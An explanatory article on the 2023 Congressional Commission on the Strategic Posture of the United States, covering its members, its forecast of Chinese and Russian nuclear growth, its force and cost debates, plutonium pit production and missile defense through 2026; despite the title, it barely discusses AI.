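# The 2023 Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States and AI in Nuclear Command

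## How the commission was set up and how it worked

Congress created the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel of twelve people, in December 2021 to review the country's nuclear policy, strategy and forces. Its final report, *America's Strategic Posture* (2023), came out on 12 October 2023. The commissioners concluded that the United States would soon face two rivals, China and Russia, with nuclear arsenals on par with its own, and that it had neither the strategy nor the forces to deal with both. Most of their 131 findings and 81 recommendations concern weapons, the plants that make them, missile defense, allies and arms control. They wrote little about artificial intelligence, and what they wrote was general.

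### Basic terms

A country's strategic posture consists of the forces it has to defend itself and its allies, along with the infrastructure and industry that support them. The US posture centers on three kinds of long-range nuclear force, known as the triad: land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. *America's Strategic Posture* (2009), the report of an earlier Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, gives each a separate role. Submarines are the most likely to survive a first strike. Land-based missiles would force an attacker to use a very large number of warheads to destroy them. Bombers are visible, so a president can move them in a crisis to show commitment to an ally.

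Theater nuclear weapons are meant for use within a region such as Europe or East Asia, not between continents. Russia has long had many more of them than the United States; the 2009 commissioners cited senior Russian experts who put the operational stock at 3,800 warheads. Extended deterrence is the US promise to deter attacks on its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. It gives allies a reason not to build their own arsenals, and it may require the United States to keep numbers or types of weapons it would not need for its own defense.

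Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people, procedures, facilities and equipment through which the president receives warning, decides and gives orders about nuclear weapons. The 2009 commissioners did not review it because a separate commission was responsible for it. The 2023 commissioners treated the triad and a modernized NC3 as the foundation of the US strategic posture. By then the government was replacing much of this hardware under a plan officials call the program of record, whose requirements date from around 2010.

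### What Congress asked for

Section 1687 of the annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022 required the commission to review US strategic posture, assess the benefits and risks of the current posture and nuclear policies, and recommend a long-term posture to the president and Congress. The review had to include a threat assessment and a detailed look at nuclear policy, strategy and force structure. Congress had given the 2009 commission nearly the same tasks, but the new law added one subject to the review, "factors affecting the strategic stability" of near-peer competitors. Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states see no compelling need or viable opportunity to use force against each other.

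The addition fits what the commission's two leaders told senators. In *Findings of the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture*, Creedon and Kyl (2023) said that Congress had acted because of Russian and Chinese behavior over the past decade and concern about whether the country could deter two nuclear peers. If that is right, the commission's main conclusion was already a concern in Congress when the commission began. Its job was to test that concern against intelligence and recommend a response.

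Democratic and Republican leaders in Congress each filled half of the twelve seats. The commissioners met from July 2022 until August 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview for lawmakers, *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* (2025). Congress moved their reporting deadline to 31 July 2023, but they missed that date too and published about ten weeks late.

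### The members and their method

The chair, Madelyn Creedon, had been the second-ranking official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that builds and maintains US warheads. Before that she had worked at the Pentagon and on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The vice chair, Jon Kyl, was a former Republican senator from Arizona who had helped lead the Senate's opposition to the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

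The other ten included people who had long disagreed about arms control. Rose Gottemoeller had been the chief US negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, and later deputy secretary general of NATO. Marshall Billingslea had been President Trump's envoy for arms control in 2020. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, had argued in print that nuclear superiority gives the United States an advantage in crises. Leonor Tomero had worked for an arms control advocacy group and for Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee before she ran nuclear and missile defense policy at the Pentagon in the first months of the Biden administration.

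The members included John Hyten, a retired Air Force general who had led Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, and then served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Franklin Miller had worked on nuclear policy and targeting in the Pentagon for decades, then served on George W. Bush's National Security Council staff. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty headed the NNSA under Trump, and Robert Scher held senior strategy posts in Obama's Pentagon. Gloria Duffy worked on dismantling former Soviet weapons in the Clinton administration. Rebeccah Heinrichs, of the conservative Hudson Institute, writes on deterrence and missile defense.

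The twelve commissioners had varied opinions but less varied experience. Nearly all had worked on defense policy inside the government, which probably made it easier for them to agree that the fundamentals of US deterrence strategy were sound and to argue about how to apply it.

The commissioners met monthly and heard more than 128 presentations. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works for the Defense Department, supplied the staff, and William Chambers, a retired Air Force major general, served as executive director. The members started with what Creedon and Kyl, the commission's two leaders, call extensive intelligence briefings, and the two base the commission's central conclusion on them. Much of that material is in a classified annex on the threat, so outside readers can assess the commission's reasoning from its forecast to its recommendations more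 easily than the forecast itself.

### What consensus cost

Creedon and Kyl wrote that the members understood from the outset that a consensus report was the most valuable thing they could produce. Consensus mattered because nuclear programs run for decades, through many changes of party control, and a report with dissents gives each party something to quote against the other. Unanimity also made it easier for Congress to treat the recommendations as a list to work through. The Congressional Research Service notes that the authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual briefings on how far the government has carried them out. A year later, House and Senate negotiators added a provision to the next act that withheld some Defense Department money until officials had given the first of these briefings.

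The commissioners reached agreement by making their wording less precise. In the preface, the two leaders write that some commissioners thought it "inevitable" that the US stockpile and the number of delivery systems should grow, but they do not say how many or which ones. The sentence oddly combines a forecast with a recommendation, but it shows that the members could not agree to put the claim in the body of the report. In the executive summary, the commission instead calls for changes to US nuclear forces "in size and/or composition", which allowed both members who wanted more warheads and those who wanted a different mix of the same number to sign.

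The commissioners mostly avoided specific recommendations on force structure, and they did not set a target for the size of the arsenal or estimate costs. They described the capabilities they thought necessary beyond the program of record and left the choice of systems to the executive branch and Congress.

The commissioners described the theater nuclear weapons they wanted without naming a specific one. They asked for weapons that were prompt, that the United States could base or send forward, that could survive a surprise attack, that offered a choice of explosive yields including low ones, and that could get through Russian and Chinese air and missile defenses. Creedon told Congress that the commission had tried to avoid endorsing specific systems, but requirements this detailed come close to doing so. Kyl has observed that a nuclear-armed cruise missile launched from the sea would meet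 them.

### The 2009 commission

William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, chaired the first commission. James Schlesinger, defense secretary under Presidents Nixon and Ford, was vice chairman. Under a 2008 law, the chairman and the senior minority member of each armed services committee appointed three members apiece. The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded and funds, managed the work. The Institute for Defense Analyses helped with the classified and technical parts because the peace institute does not handle classified material, according to the peace institute's *Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States*. Five working groups of outside experts contributed to the discussion. This commission also missed its deadline, which was 1 April 2009, and published in May.

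The 2008 law explicitly called for the number of nuclear weapons that the recommended strategy would require. The first commission declined to give one, arguing that an outside panel could not derive it. The commissioners wrote that the right number could only come from a complex decision process starting with the president, who has to decide what kinds of target to threaten and how large a reserve to keep. They added that there was no widely accepted method for working out how many weapons it takes to reassure allies or to discourage a rival from competing. The 2023 commission was also reluctant to name a figure, but Creedon and Kyl gave a different reason, which was that elected and appointed officials ought to choose it.

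The 2009 and 2023 reports describe Russia and China very differently. The 2009 commissioners wrote, "No one seriously contemplates a direct Russian attack on the United States", and they saw a chance to draw Moscow into closer partnership. In their view, Russia still drove the size of US forces because it could destroy the United States and because some allies feared it. China mattered much less. They estimated that it had about 400 weapons, with perhaps fewer than half of them deployed, and some 30 missiles able to reach the continental United States, and they judged that deterring it did not require large numbers of US weapons. The 2023 commissioners rejected this approach, writing that US strategy should no longer treat China's nuclear forces as a "lesser included" threat, meaning one that forces built to deter Russia would also cover.

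The first commission advised the United States and Russia to keep forces large enough that China would not be tempted to seek parity. It also warned that China might already be adding long-range missiles in response to US missile defenses. Both ideas remain possible explanations for the later Chinese buildup, but they imply opposite remedies.

The main priority had also changed since 2009, when it was terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The commissioners then thought a terrorist nuclear attack more likely than deliberate use by a state, and feared a "tipping point" after which many more governments would decide they needed nuclear weapons. Perry called the time "a moment of opportunity but also urgency". Creedon and Kyl quote a version of that line and explain it by the improved security environment and the worry about proliferation, but they leave out Perry's second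 reason for urgency, "an accumulation of delayed decisions about the nuclear weapon program". The second commission made a similar complaint fourteen years later, when it found shortages of workers, limited supply chains and inadequate facilities, and blamed years of inattention.

The 2009 commission was less divided than its reputation suggests. Its members wanted to keep the triad, negotiate a successor to the expiring START treaty with Russia, and balance deterrence with arms control and nonproliferation. Perry said they had failed to agree on only one significant policy issue, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and which the Senate had rejected in 1999. Baker Spring, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained within days that press coverage of this split was hiding the wide agreement elsewhere. In *Strategic Posture Commission's Report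 Provides Necessary Guidance to Congress*, Spring (2009) thought the rest of the report gave lawmakers useful direction.

The commissioners printed the cases for and against the treaty one after the other, with six arguments each. Supporters held that the United States had no plans to test and could keep its warheads reliable through computing and laboratory experiments, so it would give up little by ratifying, while other countries could test freely if the treaty failed. Opponents replied that the treaty does not define a nuclear test, and that Russia, and possibly China, was apparently carrying out low-yield tests that the United States would deny itself. They also doubted that the treaty would ever take effect, since it needs ratification by countries such as North Korea and Iran. Much of the disagreement was over whether tests too small to detect have military value. Supporters thought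 they had little or none, while opponents thought they could lead to new battlefield weapons.

The 2009 commissioners also had lesser disagreements over how soon an enemy might attack the power grid with an electromagnetic pulse and whether the world could ever eliminate nuclear weapons. They described these disagreements in their report and did not require every member to accept every sentence. The 2023 commissioners all signed the same findings and recommendations, and acknowledged their disagreement about the size of the arsenal in only one sentence of the preface.

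## Two nuclear rivals and the case for larger US forces

The commissioners' case for larger forces starts with China. They wrote that it had more than 400 nuclear warheads in 2021 and would have more than 700 by 2027, more than 1,000 by 2030 and at least 1,500 deployed by 2035. They expected Russia, which also had roughly 2,000 theater weapons, to keep a long-range arsenal about as large as the American one. When Creedon and Kyl testified before the House Armed Services Committee on 15 November 2023, its Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, put Russia's advantage in theater weapons at ten to one or more.

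### How the forecast has held up

Later official estimates support the commission's figures for China up to 2030. In its December 2025 report to Congress on China's military, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Steady growth between the commission's figures for 2021 and 2027 would have given China about 550 warheads in 2024, so it was slightly ahead of that pace. The Pentagon also found that production had slowed. Kyl had told the House that one of the commission's witnesses said the Chinese are "always ahead of schedule". That claim now looks too strong, although China would need to add only about 70 warheads a year to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030.

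The figure for 2035 is weaker because it is an extrapolation, not evidence of a Chinese plan. The Pentagon's 2022 report projected a stockpile of about 1,500 warheads by then if China kept up its pace. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which counts the world's nuclear arsenals each year, noted in *SIPRI Yearbook 2025* that 1,500 warheads would still be only about a third of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

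Whether China will be a nuclear peer therefore depends on which warheads one counts. The United States can promptly deliver about 1,800, according to *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), a commentary by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favors arms reductions. A Chinese force of 1,500 deployed warheads would come close to that number, but it would be far behind if one also counted the warheads the United States keeps in storage, which the commissioners wanted to prepare for use.

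Estimates of Russia's theater weapons have fallen somewhat. In *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2025*, Hans Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists put them at about 1,480, which would still be several times as many as the United States has.

### Why two wars could mean more nuclear weapons

The commissioners worried that Russia and China might plan an attack together, but they worried at least as much that one might take advantage of a US war with the other. Kyl told the House that the United States did not have to decide which was more likely, because either would require it to be ready for both countries at once.

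US strategy at the time provided for one major war. The commissioners wanted enough conventional forces to deter and defeat Russia in Europe and China in Asia simultaneously. They wrote that if the United States and its allies did not field these forces, the United States would have to rely more on nuclear weapons to deter or counter the second aggressor. Their requests included more long-range conventional missiles, better-protected satellites and more tanker aircraft.

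Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Kyl how a conventional war turns nuclear. Kyl pointed to Ukraine, where observers had speculated that Russia might use a theater nuclear weapon to cover its troops' retreat. In his example, a nuclear power escalates because it is losing, and the United States might consider doing the same if it were short of troops and ships in a second war. Kyl argued that strong conventional forces make a conventional war, the most probable path to a nuclear one, less likely. He said most of the early spending the commission wanted would go to those forces.

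At a launch event summarized in the Atlantic Council's *There’s a new, more dangerous, and more competitive environment afoot*, Walter Slocombe, a board director of the Washington think tank, and Lynn Rusten of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, accepted the argument that preventing conventional war is the best way to prevent nuclear war. Rusten also accepted the threat assessment, but she objected that the commissioners had looked at the problem from a military perspective and called their work one input and not the answer.

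Al Mauroni, who directed the Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies and wrote in a personal capacity, thought the two-war goal was unrealistic. The Clinton administration had planned for two simultaneous wars, and the George W. Bush administration for two that nearly overlapped, but both had the Persian Gulf and Korea in mind. In *The Strategic Posture Commission’s Amazing Trip Back to the Future*, Mauroni (2023) doubted that the military could ever have managed even that, given its shortages of transport, air defense and medical units, and noted that it had struggled to handle Iraq and Afghanistan together. He saw the two-war standard as always having been a political statement and a way to set the size of the forces.

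If Mauroni is right that the country cannot build conventional forces for two great-power wars, the commissioners' reasoning leads to greater reliance on nuclear weapons, which he did not want. He could avoid this only by giving up the aim of fighting both wars at once, or by showing that the second war is too unlikely to plan for. He took the second course and called the idea of Russia and China "teaming up" a strawman, but the commissioners' case does not depend on the two countries teaming up.

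The commissioners' reasoning also has a gap. They presented extra nuclear weapons as something the United States would need if its conventional forces were too weak, yet they recommended both a conventional and a nuclear buildup, without making the second depend on the first failing. Their separate reason for the nuclear buildup was the growing number of targets in China.

### The forces they wanted

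The commissioners wanted the government to first finish the program of record as fast as possible. They called the program "necessary but not sufficient". Kroenig, one of the twelve, said at the Atlantic Council that it replaces the old systems one for one. Kyl told the House that officials had sized it to the Russian threat alone.

Uploading, or adding stored warheads to existing missiles, is the quickest way to deploy more weapons. The United States keeps some warheads in storage as a hedge, in case a weapon type fails or the world becomes more dangerous, and many of its missiles carry fewer than they can hold. Each Minuteman III, the current land-based missile, carries one warhead, but some can carry three. The commissioners recommended preparing to load some or all of the hedge warheads. Because these warheads already exist, uploading them would increase the deployed force without enlarging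 the stockpile.

New hardware would take longer. The commissioners wanted more B-21 bombers than planned, along with more tankers to refuel them and more of the air-launched nuclear cruise missiles they will carry. They also wanted more Columbia-class submarines and more Trident missiles to arm them, but gave no quantities for any of these. They wanted Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III, to carry several warheads instead of one, and they wanted the Air Force to study putting some Sentinels on road vehicles. Mobile missiles would be harder to destroy, because an attacker knows where every silo is but would have to find a moving launcher. Putting several warheads on a missile in a fixed silo makes the force more vulnerable, because one incoming warhead could then destroy several.

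The commissioners asked for more theater nuclear weapons for regional wars, including some that the United States could deploy or base in Asia. The United States already keeps B61 bombs in Europe. The additional weapons were meant to give a president an option between doing nothing and starting a much larger exchange after a small Russian or Chinese nuclear strike.

The commissioners also planned for delays in replacing old weapons. Kyl told the House about charts showing a possible "deterrence gap", in which old weapons wear out before the new ones arrive. To guard against this, the Congressional Research Service notes, the commissioners recommended practicing adding warheads to existing missiles and preparing to reverse changes made to submarines and B-52 bombers under arms control agreements.

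### From more targets to more warheads

Chinese silos matter so much in this debate because targeting them could require a large share of US warheads. *SIPRI Yearbook 2025* counted about 350 new silos that China had finished or nearly finished. If US planners assigned two warheads to each, in case one failed or missed, they would need 700 warheads. That is 45 percent of the 1,550 that each side could deploy under New START, the treaty that expired in February 2026, and it would leave 850 for Russia and every other target in China. The commissioners published no such calculation, and the actual war plans are secret.

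The assumption of two warheads per silo is important. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, and failures were independent, one warhead per silo would leave about 70 of the 350 silos standing, two would leave 14, and three would leave about 3. The second 350 warheads would destroy 56 more silos, while the third 350 would destroy only about 11.

Many of the silos may also be empty. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon said China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. Striking only 100 would take 200 warheads, but a planner who cannot tell which silos are full has to aim at all of them. China can therefore add two warheads to the apparent US requirement by building another silo, even if it leaves the silo empty.

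Critics reject the premise that the United States must be able to destroy the silos. Planners call this aim damage limitation, which means destroying as much of an enemy's nuclear force as possible before it can launch. The Arms Control Association argues that this aim has driven up both American and Russian arsenals for decades. It also gives Russia or China a reason to fire early in a crisis, before US warheads arrive, and those warheads would then hit empty silos. If China responds to a larger US force by building more missiles, the same reasoning would call for a still larger US force.

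A country that wanted only to guarantee devastating retaliation would not need to match each new silo. In the late 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set the US requirement at 400 megatons delivered on the Soviet Union. That standard may have been arbitrary, as Harlan Ullman, a strategist at the Atlantic Council, called it in The Hill's *America’s strategic nuclear posture review is miles off the mark*, but it did not rise whenever the Soviet Union built another missile.

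The commissioners had some grounds for not returning to such a standard. They wanted US planning to respect the law of armed conflict, which forbids targeting civilians, and to threaten what enemy leaders value most. These aims rule out targeting cities as such and push planners toward military targets, which are more numerous, but they don't require targeting every silo. The Arms Control Association also goes too far when it says that without damage limitation there would be "no plausible rationale" for a larger force, because a combined Russian and Chinese first strike could destroy more US weapons than a Russian strike alone, although submarines at sea would survive.

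When Salud Carbajal, a California Democrat, asked Creedon at what point a bigger stockpile becomes redundant, she said that the country could need more weapons, different ones or both, depending on what the Pentagon decided those weapons had to threaten. Robert Soofer, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council who supported the commission's findings, thought a modest increase would probably be enough and that the United States did not have to match the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined. The Congressional Research Service mentions other analysts who thought the commission had understated the threat and who urged Washington to stop complying with New START so that it could upload more warheads.

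Both leaders denied at the House hearing that they were proposing an arms race. Creedon said they were "not recommending substantial increases in U.S. nuclear force posture". Kyl said that Russia was about 90 percent through its modernization and that the United States was trying to catch up. Scher, another commissioner, said at the Atlantic Council that both rivals were expanding whether or not the United States modernized. This is a good argument against the view that US restraint would have stopped the Chinese buildup, but it leaves open whether a larger US force would make China build faster, as critics fear.

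Mauroni thought the commissioners' denial of a nuclear increase was misleading, because loading the reserve warheads onto missiles would take the deployed force past the treaty limit. Creedon's statement is easier to defend if one counts all warheads, including those in storage, but the number on missiles matters more to an adversary.

### The missing price

The commissioners gave no cost estimate, and senators from both parties complained. At the Senate hearing on 19 October 2023, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether the commissioners had considered the cost of their 81 recommendations when the national debt was above $33 trillion. Kyl answered that the country could afford what it took to prevent a nuclear war. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to get the witnesses to agree to a cost in the tens of billions of dollars, Mauroni reports, and said she would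 not write a blank check. Creedon replied that the Defense Department had to do the analysis first.

House members pressed the same point in November. Kyl said that Congress had not asked for an estimate and that nobody could price weapons the Pentagon had yet to choose. Carbajal asked whether a cost analysis would have changed any of the recommendations, and Kyl said he did not think so. He argued that deterrence should be funded first because military leaders call it their first priority. Moulton pointed out that the commission also wanted conventional forces and that someone would have to divide the budget. Kyl replied that both were part of one strategic deterrent and that the country should not have to choose between them. Calling them one deterrent does not settle how to divide the budget, since the services still compete for the same money.

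Kyl put the cost of the existing program at about $75 billion a year, which he described as 7.5 percent of the defense budget. That budget was roughly $900 billion, so the share was closer to 8 percent. More importantly, his figure soon went out of date. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year, before Congress funded most of what the commission wanted to add.

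Mauroni compared the commission's work with NSC-68, the 1950 memorandum in which a group led by the State Department official Paul Nitze urged President Truman to build up US forces against the Soviet Union. He opened with a passage from NSC-68, changed a few country names, and let readers take it for the commission's own words. Nitze's group had estimated the cost at about $40 billion, when the defense budget was $13 billion, and left the figure out because it would overshadow the recommendations. The commissioners say they never made an estimate, so the parallel is inexact. Mauroni's argument about politics is stronger. Truman agreed to spend the money because of the Korean War, and Mauroni saw no similar shock that would get the commission's recommendations funded.

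Ullman estimated that the recommendations would require raising defense spending by a fifth to a quarter, to between $1.08 trillion and $1.12 trillion a year, and asked whether Congress would approve that short of war. He also complained that the commissioners had not said which Russian and Chinese actions they wanted to deter, given that US forces had not stopped Russia from invading Ukraine or China from threatening Taiwan. He asked why they had not considered doing without land-based missiles. He doubted the threat as well. Citing Britain's defense chief, he wrote that Russia had lost about half its military capability in Ukraine, and he added that China could not yet mount a large amphibious invasion of Taiwan.

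Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, asked whether the country could save money on land-based missiles, given that they sit in fixed, vulnerable places. Kyl talked at length about the interceptors that defend against North Korean missiles, even after Smith corrected him, and never answered the question. Supporters often describe the silos as a sponge that would soak up enemy warheads, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, later asked why they needed a new missile to do that. Kyl said the old silos had bulging walls, rust and dead wiring, and that an enemy who thought the missiles no longer worked would not bother to attack them.

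### Decisions since 2023

Sentinel's costs were already climbing when Kyl defended it. In July 2024 the Defense Department put the program at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above its 2020 estimate, and expected a delay of several years. It kept the missile because it judged that no cheaper alternative would meet the requirement. The Air Force had planned to reuse the old silos but said in 2025 that it would have to dig mostly new ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported the same year that the Minuteman III might have to stay in service until 2050. Delays to Sentinel, the program the commissioners wanted to finish first, have made the gap Kyl warned about more likely.

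Congress moved fastest on the sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, which the Biden administration had tried to cancel. At the House hearing, Creedon was more guarded about the missile than Kyl. She said it had some of the right features and could probably arrive sooner than other options, but the Pentagon had not yet done the analysis. Without waiting for that analysis, lawmakers ordered the Pentagon to establish the program in the authorization act for fiscal year 2024, which passed a month after the hearing. The Navy now plans to field the missile by 2032, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

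The government has prepared to upload more warheads but has not announced a decision on whether to do so. The Biden administration put off deciding whether China's nuclear growth required a larger deployed force. Congress has since paid to reopen missile tubes on the Ohio-class submarines, which the Navy had closed to comply with New START, and ordered the Pentagon to study and plan for adding warheads to the Minuteman III. These steps closely follow the commission's advice to create options before choosing among them.

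The Trump administration began a nuclear strategy review in March 2026. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed it at a conference near Omaha on 5 August. Colby wanted limited options that a president could rationally use and that might keep a war from escalating, which probably means more kinds of theater weapons. Neither man said whether the long-range force would grow.

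NBC News reported the same day that the review would give less weight to damage limitation. That is consistent with Colby's remark in Omaha that, between the United States and China, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". If the final review takes this line, the administration will have accepted the commission's case for theater weapons while weakening the main argument for a larger long-range arsenal. The Arms Control Association welcomes the weakening of that argument but opposes the theater weapons, arguing that more ways to fight a regional nuclear war make one more likely. Some Republicans in Congress object instead to weakening the argument for a larger arsenal. An unnamed staff member told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study "more out of line" with the president's stated position.

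Congress seems more willing to pay for theater weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the authorization act for fiscal year 2027 would approve new air-launched and ground-launched ones. The United States already has the B61-12 bomb and a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and its new air-launched cruise missile is entering full production.

The total defense budget has approached the level Ullman thought Congress would refuse. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $1.07 trillion, including extra money for strategic force modernization. The comparison is rough, because prices have risen since 2023 and much of the increase is for munitions, drones and missile defense. Congress had not agreed on a total by late November 2026. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris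 Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, expected a final figure closer to $1 trillion.

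## Weapons plants, missile defense, allies and arms control

Beyond the warheads already in storage, any larger arsenal depended on factories which, in 2023, could not make a warhead from scratch.

### Weapons plants

The core of a warhead, called a pit, is a plutonium shell that conventional explosives crush to start the nuclear explosion. The United States made pits in large numbers at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado until 1989. Since then it has maintained its arsenal almost entirely by refurbishing old warheads and reusing their pits. When the commission reported, the country could not produce a new warhead with a newly made pit, and about half of the NNSA's facilities were rated poor or very poor. That December, Creedon told reporters that "pretty much everything is behind schedule and over budget", according to Defense One's *Does the US have what it takes to keep its nuclear edge?*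 (2023).

The defense and energy secretaries had made the same complaint in 2008, when they wrote that the United States was the only nuclear weapon state in the Nonproliferation Treaty that could not produce a new warhead. Scheber (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favors nuclear modernization, said this was still true.

The commissioners wanted Congress to pay to overhaul and expand the NNSA's plants and the companies that build missiles, bombers and submarines. The plants would need enough capacity for the program of record and the commission's additions, with some to spare in case a weapon failed or the threat grew. The commissioners also asked for stable funding from year to year and for programs to train future workers. Contractors who cannot predict next year's budget are slow to hire welders and machinists, who take years to train. According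 to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress at the hearings singled out the shortage of skilled-trade workers.

Congress has not provided steady funding. In November 2026 the government was again running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly holds agencies to the previous year's spending and usually keeps them from starting new projects.

Money is only part of the problem. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 16 major NNSA projects that had passed the planning stage. Two buildings of a uranium plant at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee accounted for most of the combined overrun and delay, but seven other projects had exceeded, or were expected to exceed, their original budgets by more than 20 percent. The usual causes were poor management by the contractors who run the sites, poor work by suppliers, and rising prices. Steadier budgets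 might help with the suppliers but would do little about bad management.

Critics of the pit program say the old pits are fine. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, finished a study for Congress in March 2026 and found that the plutonium was "aging slowly". The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* suggested that this may complicate the NNSA's case for large-scale production. The agency at first withheld even the unclassified summary, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accused the agency, in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, of compromising safety and avoiding financial oversight to speed up the work. Spaulding works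 for the Union of Concerned Scientists, so these last two criticisms come largely from one organization.

The slow aging of pits weakens the case for building the plants quickly more than the case for building them at all. The United States had about 3,750 warheads in 2023, and the NNSA plans to make 80 pits a year, so replacing every pit would take about 47 years. If production reached that rate in 2035 and the oldest pits were replaced first, the last ones, made around 1989, would be about 93 years old when replaced. JASON estimated in 2006 that most pit types would last at least a century. On those figures, reaching the full rate by the mid-2030s would be soon enough, but replacing every pit at only 30 a year would take 125 years.

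Apart from aging, another reason to make new pits is that the W87-1, a warhead planned for the Sentinel missile, needs them. Sentinel can also carry the existing W87, but outside analysts estimate that there are only about 540. Putting two on each of 400 missiles, as the commission's advice on multiple warheads might require, would take 800. People who oppose the larger force therefore have much less reason to consider new pits urgent.

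Los Alamos in New Mexico would make 30 of the planned 80 pits a year, and Savannah River in South Carolina would make the other 50. The Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update* cited an earlier GAO finding that the NNSA had neither a complete schedule nor a cost estimate that met the auditors' standards. Los Alamos completed the first new pit accepted for the stockpile in October 2024, so the country can make pits again, though not yet in the planned numbers. Federal law called for 30 in 2026, and the NNSA has not publicly confirmed reaching that rate. The law also calls for 80 in 2030, a target officials told Congress in 2021 they could not meet.

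Savannah River is the larger obstacle. In October 2026 the NNSA set a budget of $23.5 billion for the plant's main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). In 2021 the agency had expected the whole project to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. There has been some progress elsewhere. In November the Department of Energy announced in *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) that the country could again produce a special alloy used in its warheads.

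### Missile defense

For two decades before the commission reported, US policy was to defend the homeland against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea and to deter Russia and China with the threat of retaliation. The 44 interceptors for this defense, in Alaska and California, could not stop a large attack.

The commissioners thought this left a gap. In a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states, China or Russia might fire a few missiles at American ports, power stations or bases to frighten the United States into staying out. A president might not want to answer such a "coercive" attack with nuclear weapons, and the attacker might count on that. The commissioners recommended defenses that could defeat an attack of this size, and research on all kinds of sensors and interceptors, including some in space. An enemy would then have to fire many more missiles to be sure of hitting anything,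 which would make the retaliation it wanted to avoid much more likely.

Russia and China have to judge US missile defenses by what they could do, whatever Washington intends. Suppose an American first strike left China with 20 usable missiles. A system that could intercept 20 missiles would be useless against China's full force, but it might stop everything that survived the strike. China could respond by building more missiles, as the 2009 commission suspected it was already doing, or by building kinds that are harder to intercept. When Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater nuclear drone in 2018, he described them as answers to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

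Supporters of missile defense can reasonably argue that 44 interceptors are too few to explain about 350 new Chinese silos. But silos last for decades, so Chinese planners must consider the defenses the United States might have over that time.

President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which led to the program now called Golden Dome, went far beyond the commission's advice. It called for a design that would defend against missile attacks of all kinds "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The commission had recommended protection only against limited attacks by Russia and China.

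The program has moved back toward that advice. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reported that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that the priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation here means a surprise attack on the country's leaders, a narrower danger than the attacks on infrastructure that worried the commissioners. Guetlein plans to finish this first stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

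The most contested part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so a defender needs a great many for a few to be in range when a missile rises. If an attacker launches more missiles from one place, the defender must multiply the whole fleet. Twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026. Flight tests begin in 2027. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first to succeed will receive another $40 million.

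Guetlein has put the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, or $18.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to do everything in the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, or $60 billion a year. Much of the difference is probably because the estimates are for different systems, since Guetlein says outsiders do not know his design. The Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on the design, so Congress has no independent estimate of the cost of what the military plans to build.

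The program has also depended on an unusual source of money, the reconciliation procedure, which lets the majority party pass a budget bill in the Senate without votes from the other side. Congress used it in July 2025 to give missile defense $24 billion. Guetlein warned the following August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November Senate appropriators cut the administration's $17 billion request in their draft bill. The Republican-led committee thought relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program, according to *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026).

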